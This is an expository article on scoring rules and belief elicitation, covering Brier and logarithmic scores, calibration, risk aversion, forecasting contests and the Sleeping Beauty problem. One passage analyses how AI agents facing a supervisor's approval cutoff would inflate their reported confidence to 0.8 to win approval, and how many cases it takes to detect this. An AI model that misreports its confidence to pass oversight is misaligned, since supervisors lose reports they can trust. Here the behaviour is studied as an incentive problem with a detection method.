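# What a reported probability means when the answer is graded: eliciting beliefs under known and unknown scoring rules

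## What a held credence, a reported probability and a scoring rule are

A scoring rule is a formula that computes a score from a stated probability and what later happened. Weather services use scoring rules to check their forecasters, economists use them to pay experimental subjects for saying what they believe, and AI researchers use them to grade language models that attach a probability to an answer. Such grading gives whoever answers a reason to prefer some numbers to others, so the reported number is hard to interpret without knowing something about the grading.

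Suppose someone believes that rain tomorrow has probability 0.7, and three people ask her for a number. A friend wants to know whether to bring an umbrella. She says "three in four", which is easy to remember and leads the friend to the same decision as 0.7 would. An examiner on a meteorology course will mark her by the squared distance between her number and the outcome (1 for rain, 0 for a dry day), so she writes 0.7. A contest organiser has one prize for the entry closest to the outcome, and hundreds of people have entered. She enters 1, because if it rains, any lower number will lose to someone who entered a higher one. She can rightly give three different numbers while still believing 0.7, and she misleads nobody as long as each asker knows what they asked for.

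### Belief, report and score

Her *held credence* is 0.7. The term means the degree of belief, from 0 to 1, that she has in a claim, whatever she says about it. This is a working definition, and it leaves open what having a degree of belief consists in, which philosophers dispute. The number she gives is her *reported probability*, or *report* for short, and she is the *respondent*, a word that covers a language model as well as a person. Schlag, Tremewan and van der Weele (2014), in *A Penny for Your Thoughts*, a survey of how economists elicit beliefs, write p for the belief and r for the report. It helps to keep the two letters apart from the start. With y for the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it does not), the two best-known scoring rules are:

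Brier score: (r − y)²

Logarithmic score: −ln r if the event happens, −ln(1 − r) if it does not

A reported 0.7 probability of rain gets a Brier score of 0.09 if it rains and 0.49 if it stays dry. The logarithmic scores are 0.36 and 1.20.

Both formulas measure error, so lower is better. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, find that most recent papers minimise the score, but Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, treat it as a reward to maximise. The original Brier score, from Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, adds the squared errors for "rain" and "no rain", so it ranges from 0 to 2 and is exactly twice the one-number version above.

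The respondent has to answer before she knows the outcome, so she can only judge a report by its *expected score*, which is the score if it rains times her credence in rain, plus the score if it stays dry times her credence in a dry day. A scoring rule is *proper* if reporting the held credence gives the best expected score, whatever that credence is. It is *strictly proper* if no other report does as well. Some natural-looking rules, such as the plain distance between r and y, are not proper and reward false reports.

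### Why the truth scores best under the Brier rule

The proof that the Brier score is strictly proper takes two lines. For a respondent with credence p who reports r,

expected score = p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r²

= p(1 − p) + (p − r)²

The term p(1 − p) is the same for every report. The other term, (p − r)², is zero when r equals p and positive otherwise. The expected penalty for reporting r is therefore (p − r)² higher than for truthfully reporting p.

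With p = 0.7, the honest report has an expected score of 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. Suppose she reports 0.9 instead. If it rains, which she thinks is more likely, she scores 0.01 instead of 0.09. If it stays dry, she scores 0.81 instead of 0.49. Weighted by her credences, the gain is 0.056 and the loss is 0.096, so her expected score is 0.04 worse, which matches the formula's (0.7 − 0.9)².

The squared term also means that small departures from a credence add very little to the expected penalty. Giving the examiner the friend's "three in four" would have raised hers by 0.0025. A respondent gains almost nothing by working out whether her credence is 0.70 or 0.75, so a round number reported under a Brier score is weak evidence that she holds exactly that credence.

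The logarithmic score is also strictly proper, but it penalizes misreports by different amounts. For someone with a credence of 0.7 in rain, reporting 0.9 instead of 0.7 raises the expected penalty from 0.61 to 0.76. Reporting 1 adds only 0.09 to the expected penalty under the Brier rule but makes it infinite under the logarithmic rule, because scoring a dry day would require the logarithm of zero. No experimenter can impose an infinite penalty. Schlag and colleagues point out that the rule needs a cap in practice, which makes it no longer strictly proper.

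All of this depends on two assumptions. The first is that the respondent cares about the score in proportion to its size. Someone who dreads a large loss more than proportionately may prefer to report a probability nearer to 0.5 than her credence. The second is that the report does not affect the outcome, which is safe to assume for rain but less safe for a manager's published forecast of whether her own project will finish on time.

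### What a score can and cannot say about a belief

Under a proper scoring rule, a respondent gets the best expected score, by her own reckoning, by reporting what she believes, but the rule doesn't guarantee that her belief is accurate. Suppose she believes the probability of rain tomorrow is 0.7, but rain falls on only 40% of the days that look to her like tomorrow. Under the Brier rule, 0.7 is still the report she expects to score best. Substituting the frequency 0.4 for p in the identity above shows that her honest reports will average 0.24 + 0.09 = 0.33 over many such days. If she had reported 0.5 each time while still believing 0.7, she would have averaged a better score of 0.25.

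So a false report can score better than an honest one for a particular outcome, even under a strictly proper rule. The respondent could not have exploited this, because she can calculate only with her own probability. Someone reading the scores afterwards cannot take a bad score as a sign of a dishonest report, or a good one as proof that she said what she believed. One dry day also does not show that 0.7 was wrong.

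Gneiting and Raftery distinguish these two uses of a scoring rule. In elicitation, it encourages the respondent to be careful and honest; in evaluation, it measures how good the forecasts were and ranks the people or methods that made them. Schlag and colleagues consider only elicitation, and they say that truth plays no role in their survey. Philosophers also apply the same formulas directly to credences, with no report in between. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Accuracy and Veritist Accounts of Epistemic Utility for Credences* uses the Brier score to measure how far a person's credences are from the truth. An examiner can score only the reported probability, so the result describes the credence only if the report matches it.

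Even as a measure of accuracy, a score depends on the rule that produced it. Waghmare and Ziegel warn that different proper rules will rank imperfect forecasters differently, however much data there is. Suppose it rains ten days running. One forecaster gives rain a probability of 0.6 every day, and another gives it 0.99 on nine of the days and 0.001 on the tenth. Both may be reporting their beliefs honestly. With lower scores being better, the second forecaster has the better average Brier score (0.10 against 0.16), but the first has the better average logarithmic score (0.51 against 0.70), because the logarithmic rule heavily penalises the second forecaster's one confident mistake.

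### Calibration, and why it is not enough

People often judge forecasters by *calibration*, the agreement between reported probabilities and observed frequencies. For a well-calibrated forecaster, about 70% of the claims given a probability of 70% turn out true. Brier published an early check of calibration on 85 forecasts of rain. Rain fell in about half the cases where the forecast probability was 0.80 or more, and in 29% of the cases where it was between 0.40 and 0.59. Rain fell more often when the forecasters gave it a higher probability, so their forecasts were informative, but they overestimated the chance of rain and Brier advised them to adjust their scale.

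A forecaster can be well calibrated and still tell the reader almost nothing. Brier's paper also has a table of forecasts for ten days, three of which were rainy. A forecaster who said 0.3 every day would have been perfectly calibrated, but would not have helped anyone decide which days to stay in. That forecaster would have scored 0.21 on the one-number version of the score. The actual forecasts, which varied from day to day, scored 0.095. Someone who said 1 on the three wet days and 0 on the seven dry ones would also have been perfectly calibrated, and would have scored zero.

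The algebra of the proof explains the gap. Collect all the days on which a forecaster gave the same number r, and let f be the share of those days on which it rained. The average Brier score over the group is

f(1 − f) + (f − r)²

which is the earlier identity with an observed frequency where the credence stood. Calibration gets rid of (f − r)². It does nothing about f(1 − f), which shrinks only if the forecaster manages to sort the days into groups where it nearly always rains and groups where it hardly ever does. Gneiting and Raftery call the concentration of the forecasts their *sharpness*, and hold that a forecaster should aim for as much of it as calibration allows. A forecast that just repeats the historical average for the date is calibrated by construction, they note, and often not sharp.

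The f(1 − f) term depends on the climate as well as on the forecaster. In a desert where it rains on 2% of days, a forecaster with no skill can report 0.02 every day and get a Brier score of about 0.02. Two forecasters' scores are directly comparable only if both forecast the same events.

In the 1920s, the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey recognized that the best degree of belief depends on which cases a person treats alike. His example, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is a man who thinks the same way about all yellow toadstools. The best degree of belief for him to have that one of them is unwholesome is the proportion that are. This holds only if he treats them all alike, and someone who can tell one yellow toadstool from another can do better.

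Calibration also fails as a test of honesty. If a forecaster's credence in rain is 0.9 on half the days and 0.1 on the other half, and it rains with those frequencies, she can report 0.5 every day and be perfectly calibrated without ever reporting what she believes. A strictly proper rule gives her a worse expected score for this than for honest reports. Under the Brier score, the difference is (0.4)² = 0.16 a day.

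### Where scoring rules came from

Glenn Brier, who worked at the US Weather Bureau, wrote that people had argued about how to check forecasts for more than half a century. The forecasts that scored best were often not the most useful, and a forecaster could end up "hedging" or "playing the system" because the score was easier to analyse than the weather. Brier thought it difficult, perhaps impossible, to find a checking scheme with no bad influence on forecasters in general, but he believed he had one for forecasts stated as probabilities. A section of the Bureau had been trying it on six-hour rain forecasts for some months. Brier attributed part of the early criticism to disillusionment, as the forecasters learned how seldom they could predict rain with confidence.

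In his 1950 paper, Brier showed that a forecaster who must report the same probability on every occasion scores best by reporting the observed frequency. He also asserted, correctly, that his score encourages honest estimates from day to day. Waghmare and Ziegel credit him with showing this, but he did not derive it.

The statistician I. J. Good proposed the logarithmic rule in 1952, in a paper on rational decisions. In 1956 John McCarthy, the designer of the programming language Lisp, stated clearly what makes a rule proper. In a letter to the economist Martin Shubik, McCarthy (1981) recalled that the problem was how to pay a weatherman so that he "will tell you his actual subjective probabilities". He had then asked how to make the weatherman carry out the experiments his client would want, and found that the solution amounts to selling him the client's business and adding a fair side bet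 on the weather. McCarthy also wrote that someone named Gleason had pointed out an error in the 1956 paper, affecting the case of just two possible weathers, but that he had lost interest and never understood what was wrong. Gneiting and Raftery trace the word "proper" to a 1968 paper by Robert Winkler and Allan Murphy.

Leonard Savage, a founder of the modern theory of subjective probability, gave the subject its classic treatment in 1971. His paper followed at least ten years of discussion with the Italian probabilist Bruno de Finetti, according to *個人的確率の抽出に関する1971年のサヴェジ氏の論文の第10節について* (Sono, 2006), a commentary on its final section. *Proper Scores for Probability Forecasters* (Hendrickson and Buehler, 1971) extended McCarthy's result beyond finite lists of outcomes.

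Savage's paper gives a single description of every strictly proper rule for a yes-or-no event, which the Brier score illustrates. Plotted against the held credence p, the expected Brier score for a fixed report r is a straight line, p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r². The expected score for honest reporting is an arch, p(1 − p). The line for r touches the arch at p = r and lies above it by (p − r)² everywhere else, so a respondent who wants a low score should report her own credence. The logarithmic score has a different arch, −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p), and its infinite penalties arise because this arch is vertical at both ends. Any other smooth arch that curves downward along its whole length also yields a strictly proper rule, with its tangent lines giving the scores.

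## Working out which report a known rule rewards

The two-line proof for the Brier score uses a calculation that works for any *stated rule*, a scoring rule the respondent knows before she answers. We write her expected score as a function of her report, find the report that maximizes it, and compare that report with her held credence p.

The respondent again has a credence of 0.7 in rain. Most of the rules below are stated as rewards, so higher scores are better in this section, and the Brier score becomes 1 − (r − y)².

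### Linear scores, accuracy and abstention

Suppose the meteorology examiner drops the square and awards 1 minus the plain distance between report and outcome. The respondent gets r if it rains and 1 − r if it stays dry, so

expected score = pr + (1 − p)(1 − r)

= (1 − p) + (2p − 1)r

The expected score is a straight line in r, so it is highest at one end. At p = 0.7 the line slopes upwards, and reporting 1 has an expected score of 0.7, compared with 0.58 for the honest report. Reporting 1 maximizes the expected score for any credence above 0.5, and reporting 0 does so for any credence below 0.5. At exactly 0.5, every report has the same expected score.

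Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*, point out that the linear score is strictly proper for the median of a quantity, such as next month's demand for a product, so it rewards forecasters for reporting their median honestly. When the quantity can only be 1 (rain) or 0 (dry), the median is 1 for anyone who thinks rain more likely than not, and 0 for anyone who thinks it less likely. An examiner who asks for a probability of rain and scores it this way will therefore receive ones and zeros instead of the forecasters' probabilities.

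With more than two outcomes, probabilities that don't add up to 1 can have a smaller total error than ones that do. Levinstein (2017), in *A Pragmatist's Guide to Epistemic Utility*, imagines someone drawing a ball at random from an urn that holds one red, one green and one blue ball. A person who gives each colour a probability of 1/3 is off by a total of 4/3 whichever ball is drawn, while a person who gives every colour a probability of 0 is off by only 1, even though one of the balls is certain to be drawn.

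Accuracy scoring awards one point if the report is on the right side of 0.5 and nothing otherwise. A respondent with a credence of 0.7 in rain expects 0.7 points from any report above 0.5 and 0.3 from any report below it. The honest report is among the best, so the rule is proper. *A User-Focused Approach to Evaluating Probabilistic and Categorical Forecasts* (Loveday, Taggart and Khanarmuei, 2023) lists the misclassification rate among the proper scores for that reason. But 0.51 and 0.99 have the same expected score as 0.7, so which of them she reports will depend on habit or on how sure she would like to sound.

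Some tests also let the respondent decline to answer. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer costs L points, and *abstention*, for example by saying "I don't know", earns nothing. If p is her credence that her best answer is right, the expected score for answering is

p − L(1 − p)

This is positive when p is above L/(1 + L), the *correctness threshold*, or t. With L = 1 the threshold is 0.5, so a respondent at 0.7 expects to gain 0.4 points by answering and should answer. With L = 3 the threshold is 0.75, and she should abstain because answering would lose her 0.2 points on average. An examiner who only wants answers from people who are at least 90% sure can use L = t/(1 − t) to set a penalty of 9. Raising L lowers a respondent's *coverage*, the share of questions she answers, without changing what she knows.

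### Proper rules as mixtures of decisions

An answer-or-abstain test collects decisions instead of numbers, but the two are closely related. Levinstein's explanation starts with Alice, who is deciding whether to take an umbrella. If it rains, she loses 1 with the umbrella and 4 without it. If it stays dry, she loses 2 with it and nothing without it. Taking the umbrella leaves her 3 better off if it rains and 2 worse off if it doesn't, so she should take it if her credence in rain is above 2/5, whether that credence is 0.41 or 0.99.

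Any choice between acting and not acting on an event can be described by a threshold q and the size of the stakes. We can scale the stakes so that Alice loses 1 − q if she fails to act and the event happens, and q if she acts and it doesn't. Her expected loss is (1 − p)q if she acts and p(1 − q) if she doesn't, so acting is better exactly when p is above q. The choice between answering and abstaining has the same structure. A wrong answer loses L, and abstaining when the answer would have been right forgoes 1. Dividing both by 1 + L gives q and 1 − q, where q = t.

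Now suppose that many people will use the respondent's report r, each with a different threshold. They act if r is above their threshold, and she bears all their losses. Let m(q) be the weight on decisions with threshold q. If the event happens, the losses come from people with thresholds above r, who failed to act. If it does not, they come from people with thresholds below r, who acted for nothing:

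loss if the event happens: ∫ (1 − q) m(q) dq, for q from r to 1

loss if it does not: ∫ q m(q) dq, for q from 0 to r

At every threshold, reporting r = p leads to the decision the forecaster expects to be best, so no other report can have a lower expected total loss. Any choice of weights therefore gives a proper rule, and the rule is strictly proper if every range of thresholds has some weight.

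Conversely, apart from some technical exceptions, every proper rule for a yes-or-no event is a mixture of this kind. The result is usually named after Schervish, whose method in *A General Method for Comparing Probability Assessors* (1989) covers all proper scoring rules and all simple two-decision problems. *Information, Divergence and Risk for Binary Experiments* (2009) traces an earlier version to Shuford and colleagues in 1966.

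The Brier score is the mixture that gives every threshold a weight of 2. The first integral becomes ∫ 2(1 − q) dq from r to 1, which is (1 − r)², and the second becomes ∫ 2q dq from 0 to r, which is r². These are the two Brier penalties. The logarithmic score gives threshold q a weight of 1/(q(1 − q)), which grows without limit near 0 and 1. *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) checks the logarithmic case numerically. In its simulated betting rounds, the weighted threshold losses of each method for combining forecasts matched that method's shortfall in logarithmic score to four decimal places.

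The mixture also explains the size of the penalty for a false report. If the respondent believes 0.7 and reports 0.9, she misleads only the people with thresholds between the two numbers. They act when, by her own credence, they should not, and a person with threshold q has an expected loss of q − 0.7. Integrating these losses over q with a weight of 2 gives 0.04, which is the (0.7 − 0.9)² of the earlier proof.

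Differentiating the two integrals gives a quick test of whether a smooth rule is proper. Let g₁(r) be the loss if the event happens and g₀(r) the loss if it does not. The weight at r has to equal both −g₁′(r)/(1 − r) and g₀′(r)/r. If the two expressions disagree or are negative anywhere, the rule is not proper. For the Brier score, both are 2. For the linear score, they are 1/(1 − r) and 1/r, which agree only at 0.5, so the score doesn't match the losses from any set of yes-or-no decisions. Accuracy scoring isn't smooth, but it is still a mixture, with all its weight at the threshold 0.5.

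### Why the purpose still matters

All strictly proper rules reward the same report, but they can rank imperfect forecasters differently because they weight errors differently, as in the earlier example of ten rainy days. Witkowski and colleagues give an example in which the true probability is 0.7, one forecaster reports 0.9 and another reports 0.51. Under the Brier score, these errors add 0.04 and 0.0361 to the forecasters' expected penalties, so the second forecaster does better. Witkowski and colleagues then apply the spherical score, another strictly proper rule, which divides the probability given to the actual outcome by √(r² + (1 − r)²), where r is the reported probability. Higher scores are better, and the first forecaster has the higher expected score, 0.73 to 0.71.

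The disagreement comes from how the two scores weight thresholds. The report of 0.9 misleads people with thresholds between 0.7 and 0.9, and the report of 0.51 misleads those with thresholds between 0.51 and 0.7. By the formula Levinstein gives, the spherical score puts nearly three times as much weight on a threshold of 0.5 as on thresholds close to 0 or 1, so it penalises the report of 0.51 more heavily than the Brier score does.

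Someone with a decision to make may not care about either average. Loveday and colleagues imagine a city that cancels its New Year's Eve fireworks if the chance of a thunderstorm is above 60%. If the true chance is 70%, the city should cancel, and it will if the forecast is 90% but not if it is 51%. An organiser who cancels only above 80% should go ahead, and will do so with the 51% forecast but not with the 90% one.

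Levinstein concludes that the right rule for a person depends on the decisions she expects to face. The Brier score suits someone who will be offered a bet at a price picked at random. For the probability that his house will burn down in the next year, he thinks the logarithmic score comes closer, because he would pay a different amount for insurance at 0.01 than at 0.0001. The fit is still imperfect, since he would act the same way at one in a million as at one in ten million.

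Usually an evaluator doesn't know the users' thresholds. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) finds no obvious reason to prefer one strictly proper rule to the others. An evaluator can avoid choosing one by plotting each forecaster's average loss at every threshold, in what meteorologists call a Murphy diagram, as Loveday and colleagues recommend. If one forecaster's curve is lower everywhere, that forecaster scores at least as well as the others under every proper rule. If the curves cross, the ranking depends on how the rule weights the thresholds, so somebody has to decide which users matter. *Valid sequential inference on probability forecast performance* (2021) likewise suggests basing the comparison on several rules or all of them.

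The choice of rule also affects how hard a respondent will work before she answers. Liu and Saona (2026), in *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents*, consider an analyst who starts at 0.5 and can do research that will move her to either 0.75 or 0.25. The research raises her expected payment from 0.5 to 0.75 under accuracy scoring, but only from 0.75 to 0.8125 under the Brier payment. The second gain is a quarter the size of the first, even though both rules pay between 0 and 1. Li, Hartline and colleagues (2022), in *Optimization of Scoring Rules*, find that the quadratic rule can be much worse than the best available rule at rewarding effort. For a single quantity, the best rule pays for being on the correct side of what everyone expected beforehand. An examiner who mainly wants respondents to study the question may therefore prefer a rule that gives her less information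 about what they concluded.

### Risk aversion and bonuses

So far the respondent has wanted the highest expected score. If the score is money, she may also dislike uncertainty about how much she will get. Suppose the examiner pays 1 − (r − y)² and the respondent values a payment at its square root, so that each extra penny matters less to her than the one before. She now chooses r to maximise

p√(1 − (1 − r)²) + (1 − p)√(1 − r²)

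Setting the slope to zero at p = 0.7 gives a report of about 0.65. By moving towards 0.5, she gives up a little expected money to bring the two possible payments closer together.

The more risk-averse the forecaster, the further her report moves from her credence. In Liu and Saona's example, an analyst with a credence of 0.75 receives 100 times the Brier payment. If she reports 0.75, she gets either 93.75 or 43.75, with an average of 81.25. If she reports 0.5, she gets 75 whatever happens, and a sufficiently risk-averse analyst will prefer that. An investor who takes 0.5 to be her credence will conclude that she has no view on which outcome is more likely.

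If the examiner knows how the respondent values money, she can adjust the payment to undo the distortion. She would pay the square-root respondent the square of the Brier payment, (1 − (r − y)²)². Its square root is the ordinary Brier payment, so the best report goes back to 0.7. But she seldom knows how a respondent values money. Liu and Saona find that payment rules that keep honesty optimal at every level of risk aversion in their model can reveal at most which side of 0.5 the credence is on. Paying in chances of winning a fixed prize, as a *binarized scoring rule* does, avoids this limit because people prefer a higher chance of winning whatever their attitude to risk.

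A respondent may also have a reason to sound confident. Suppose the examiner adds a bonus of b times r to the Brier payment. The expected total is a constant plus

br − (r − p)²

which is largest at r = p + b/2. With b = 0.2, the respondent at 0.7 should report 0.8. The exaggeration costs her 0.01 in expected Brier score and earns her an extra 0.02 in bonus. Everyone with a credence of 0.9 or more will report 1.

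Lovén, Do and colleagues (2026) derive the general version in *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma*, for AI agents that must report their confidence before a supervisor approves an action. A small bonus that rises smoothly with the report raises the best report under the Brier score by half the bonus's slope. Under the logarithmic score, the shift is the slope times p(1 − p), which gives a report of about 0.74 in the example. This shift shrinks towards zero for credences near 0 or 1.

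An approval cutoff distorts reports more than a smooth bonus does. If the supervisor approves every report of 0.8 or above, then under Lovén and colleagues' formula an agent with a lower credence reports exactly 0.8 whenever approval is worth more to it than the squared gap between its credence and the cutoff. At a credence of 0.7, the squared gap is only 0.01. If approval is worth 0.2, the agent reports 0.8 at every credence from about 0.35 up to 0.8.

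Someone who knows the size of a smooth bonus can subtract its effect from the report. Otherwise, the only check is to compare many reports with their outcomes. By Lovén and colleagues' bound, about 600 cases are enough to detect an exaggeration of 0.1 with a 5% chance of either a false alarm or a miss. For an exaggeration half that size, the bound is four times as many cases.

### Contests

When only the best score wins a prize, a respondent has to consider the other entries as well as the chance of rain. Suppose she has one rival and knows he will report 0.7. Any higher report will be closer to the outcome if it rains, and any lower report will be closer if it stays dry. If her own credence in rain is 0.7, she has a 70% chance of winning with any report above his, but only an even chance if she reports honestly and ties with him.

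A respondent who believes only 0.6 should also report a higher probability than he does. Her honest report would win 40% of the time, and 0.71 would win 60% of the time. Any report above his gives her the same chance of the prize, so if she cares at all about her score she will choose the lowest one, 0.71. Moving from 0.60 to 0.71 worsens her expected Brier score by 0.0121, which is worthwhile for any prize worth more than about 0.06 on the same scale.

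Lichtendahl and Winkler (2007), in *Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters*, model a forecaster who earns a proper score but also wants to do better than another forecaster. They show that she should typically exaggerate towards 0 or 1. Well-calibrated forecasters who do this will look overconfident, and so will a decision maker who takes their numbers at face value. The paper also shows that a decision maker who allows for the exaggeration can remain well calibrated. This is harder when forecasters care only about winning a prize, because those who believe 0.55 and those who believe 0.95 may then report the same probability.

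Real contestants reason this way. Witkowski and colleagues quote Andrew Landgraf, who won a 2017 contest on Kaggle, a machine-learning competition website, to forecast American college basketball. He built one model of the games and another of his competitors' likely entries, then searched for the entry most likely to finish in the top five.

The same paper proves that no contest with a deterministic way of picking the winner can always make honesty strictly best. Such a contest has only finitely many possible results, whereas a respondent has infinitely many possible reports, so some of them must do equally well. The solution is to pick the winner by a weighted lottery. It builds on Kilgour and Gerchak (2004), in *Elicitation of Probabilities Using Competitive Scoring Rules*, who compare each forecaster with the average of the others. A respondent cannot change the others' scores, so subtracting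 their average from hers leaves her best report where it was. In the lottery, each of n forecasters wins with a probability of

1/n + (1/n) × (own score − average score of the others)

where the score is a bounded proper one, such as the Brier payment. The respondent who believes 0.6 and faces a rival at 0.7 now has a 50.5% chance of winning if she is honest and 49.9% if she reports 0.71.

As those two figures also show, an organiser who wants honest reports has to accept a lottery that is close to a coin toss. With a hundred entrants, even the best forecaster's chance of winning can't exceed 2%. For two forecasters and one event, Witkowski and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, no other honest contest picks the more accurate forecaster more often. With many events, the organiser can do better by running a separate lottery on each and giving the prize to whoever wins the most.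 If the events are independent, the best forecaster's chance of winning the prize approaches certainty as the number of events grows. This version keeps respondents honest only if they also believe the events are independent, which is plausible for rain in distant cities but not for a set of questions about one election.

Lichtendahl and Winkler's own remedy is a joint scoring rule based on sharing business between the forecasters, and they show that it is strictly proper. An organiser who only wants a good average may not need a remedy. Witkowski and colleagues cite a later result by Lichtendahl and others that, when forecasters have some shared and some private information, the simple average of exaggerated reports is more accurate than that of honest ones. Witkowski and colleagues reply that better methods of combining forecasts consistently outperform the simple average and can take advantage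 of honest reports.

The table lists the best report for a respondent with a credence of 0.7 under each arrangement. The last column is for a reader who knows the arrangement and wants to infer the credence from the report. In the rows on abstention, 0.7 is the respondent's credence in their best answer.

| What the respondent faces | Best report at a credence of 0.7 | Credences that fit the report |
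|---|---|---|
| Brier or logarithmic score | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 1 minus the distance to the outcome | 1 | Any above 0.5 |
| Accuracy | Anything above 0.5 | Any above 0.5 |
| Answer or abstain, L = 1 | Answer | Any above 0.5 |
| Answer or abstain, L = 3 | Abstain | Any below 0.75 |
| Brier payment, square-root utility | About 0.65 | About 0.7 |
| Brier payment plus a bonus of 0.2r | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Brier payment plus 0.2 for reporting at least 0.8 | 0.8 | About 0.35 to 0.8 |
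| One prize, one rival at 0.7 | Anything above 0.7 | Any above 0.5 |
| Lottery weighted by Brier payments | 0.7 | 0.7 |

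## Deciding what is scored: the Sleeping Beauty problem

In the Sleeping Beauty problem, the number of reports the respondent gives depends on the event she is reporting on, whereas in the arrangements of the last section she gave one report about one event. Philosophers have argued about the problem for a quarter of a century and disagree, among other things, about whether a scoring rule can settle what she should believe.

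Researchers put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. They wake her briefly on Monday whatever the result, and again on Tuesday only if the coin landed tails. After each waking they give her a drug that makes her forget it, so she cannot tell whether it is Monday or Tuesday. She knows all this in advance. When she wakes, how confident should she be that the coin landed heads? People who answer 1/3 are called thirders, and people who answer 1/2 are called halfers.

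### The arguments for 1/3 and 1/2

Elga (2000), in *Self-locating belief and the Sleeping Beauty problem*, made the case famous and argued for 1/3. If the researchers repeat the experiment many times, about a third of the wakings will follow heads, because each tails produces two wakings and each heads only one. A simulation of 100,000 experiments in the online post *Anthropical Motte and Bailey in two versions of Sleeping Beauty* gave heads on 33.2% of wakings and in 50.2% of experiments. A halfer, who answers 1/2, can accept both figures and deny only that Beauty should base her answer on the share of wakings.

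Elga's main argument starts from the three possibilities when Beauty wakes, without using frequencies or bets: Monday with heads, Monday with tails, and Tuesday with tails. If she learned that the coin had landed tails, she would have no reason to think Monday more likely than Tuesday, because the two wakings feel the same to her and belong to the same course of events. So the two tails possibilities should have equal credence. Now suppose she learns instead that it is Monday. The researchers wake her on Monday however the coin lands, so they could just as well toss it on Monday night. It would be strange for her to have any credence but 1/2 that a fair coin not yet tossed will land heads. So Monday with heads and Monday with tails should also have equal credence, which makes the credence in each of the three possibilities 1/3.

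David Lewis replied in 2001 that Beauty's credence should stay at 1/2, which everyone agrees it was on Sunday. She knew then that she would wake up at least once without remembering any earlier waking, so she learns nothing new about the coin when she wakes up and has no reason to change her credence.

Elga concedes that Beauty learns nothing new about how the world is and that nothing has gone wrong with her reasoning. He also accepts that on Sunday she can rightly assign heads a probability of 1/2 while being certain that she will assign it 1/3 the next day. He explains the change by saying that her own position in time has become relevant to how the coin lands. Her credence in heads is 1/2 if it is Monday and 0 if it is Tuesday. Since her credence that it is Monday is 2/3, the weighted average is 1/3.

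Lewis's view also has an awkward consequence. On his view, Beauty gives 1/2 to heads and 1/4 to each of the two tails wakings. If she is then told that it is Monday, heads has twice the credence of tails, so she should be 2/3 confident that a fair coin will land heads, even if it hasn't been tossed yet. Lewis accepted this on the grounds that she has learned something about the future, namely that she isn't in it yet. Kierland and Monton, in *Minimizing Inaccuracy for Self-Locating Beliefs* (2005), find the 2/3 implausible, though they don't claim to have a conclusive argument against it.

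Double halfers keep 1/2 both before and after Beauty learns that it is Monday. Bostrom's *Sleeping beauty and self-location* (2007) proposes a hybrid model along these lines. Bostrom argues that the model is consistent with the ordinary rule for updating on evidence, even though the credence in tails stays the same when Beauty learns that it is Monday, which rules out one of the tails possibilities.

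A variant devised by Michael Titelbaum makes trouble for double halfers. A friend rolls a die and, depending on the result, leaves red paper by Beauty's bed on Monday and blue paper on Tuesday, or the other way round. Suppose she wakes and sees red. If the coin landed tails, she was certain to see red at one of her wakings, but if it landed heads, the chance was only 1/2. A double halfer who updates on the fact that she sees red at some waking gets

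(1/2 × 1/2) / (1/2 × 1/2 + 1/2 × 1) = 1/3

for heads. Blue paper would have had the same effect. So a piece of paper that has nothing to do with the coin turns her into a thirder. The philosopher R. A. Briggs counts this as a reason to prefer 1/3 that needs no scores or bets. It does not affect Lewis, whose Beauty also takes account of which waking she might be at and stays at 1/2 whichever colour she sees.

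### Adding the scores or averaging them

Kierland and Monton propose instead that Beauty should aim for the credence with the lowest expected inaccuracy, as measured by the Brier score. They apply the score directly to credences, but the arithmetic is the same if Beauty writes down a report and the researchers grade it.

Suppose she will report the same probability of heads, r, every time she wakes, since she can't tell one waking from another. On Sunday, when halfers and thirders alike give heads a credence of 1/2, she works out which r to plan on. The Brier score is again a penalty, so lower is better. If the researchers score every waking and add the scores,

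expected score = ½(1 − r)² + ½(r² + r²)

The slope is 3r − 1, which is zero at r = 1/3. Planning to report 1/3 has an expected score of 1/3, compared with 3/8 for planning to report 1/2. If each run counts only once, because the researchers average the two scores when the coin lands tails,

expected score = ½(1 − r)² + ½r²

This is lowest at r = 1/2, where it is 1/4, compared with 5/18 for a report of 1/3.

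Both results hold for every strictly proper scoring rule, not only the Brier score. Adding the scores across awakenings gives tails twice the weight of heads. A credence of 1/3 in heads gives the same weighting, so a report of 1/3 has the best expected total. Averaging the scores instead weights heads and tails equally, so the best report is 1/2.

Beauty may not know which method the researchers will use. If her probability that they will add the scores is q, then her report counts 2q + (1 − q) = 1 + q times on average when the coin lands tails, and her best report is 1/(2 + q). At q = 1/2 that is 0.4, which neither halfers nor thirders defend as her credence in heads. She reports 0.4 because she is uncertain about the grading, so it shouldn't be read as her credence.

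Even "averaging" is ambiguous when there is more than one run. Suppose the researchers run the experiment twice and average over all the wakings in both runs. The coin lands heads twice with probability 1/4, and then every waking is a heads waking. It lands heads once with probability 1/2, and then a third of the wakings are heads wakings. The weight on heads is therefore 1/4 + 1/2 × 1/3 = 5/12, which is the best report. With more runs, the best report falls towards 1/3, because almost any long series has about twice as many tails wakings as heads wakings.

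Kierland and Monton consider an argument for each method. Beauty has an opinion at every waking, so perhaps she should want all her opinions to be as accurate as possible overall, which means adding up their inaccuracies. Or perhaps she should care only about the opinion she is forming now. She doesn't know which waking this is, so her best estimate of that opinion's inaccuracy is the average over the wakings in a run. Kierland and Monton find neither argument conclusive. They think both aims are permissible, and therefore that both 1/3 and 1/2 are permissible answers.

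However, the case for averaging is weaker than it looks, because the expected inaccuracy of her current opinion depends on how likely she thinks each waking is. With Lewis's credences it is ½(1 − r)² + ½r², as in the averaging formula. With Elga's it is ⅓(1 − r)² + ⅔r², which is lowest at r = 1/3. So a thirder who cares only about her current opinion can still arrive at 1/3. Halfers and thirders each get back the credence they started with, as expected with a strictly proper rule.

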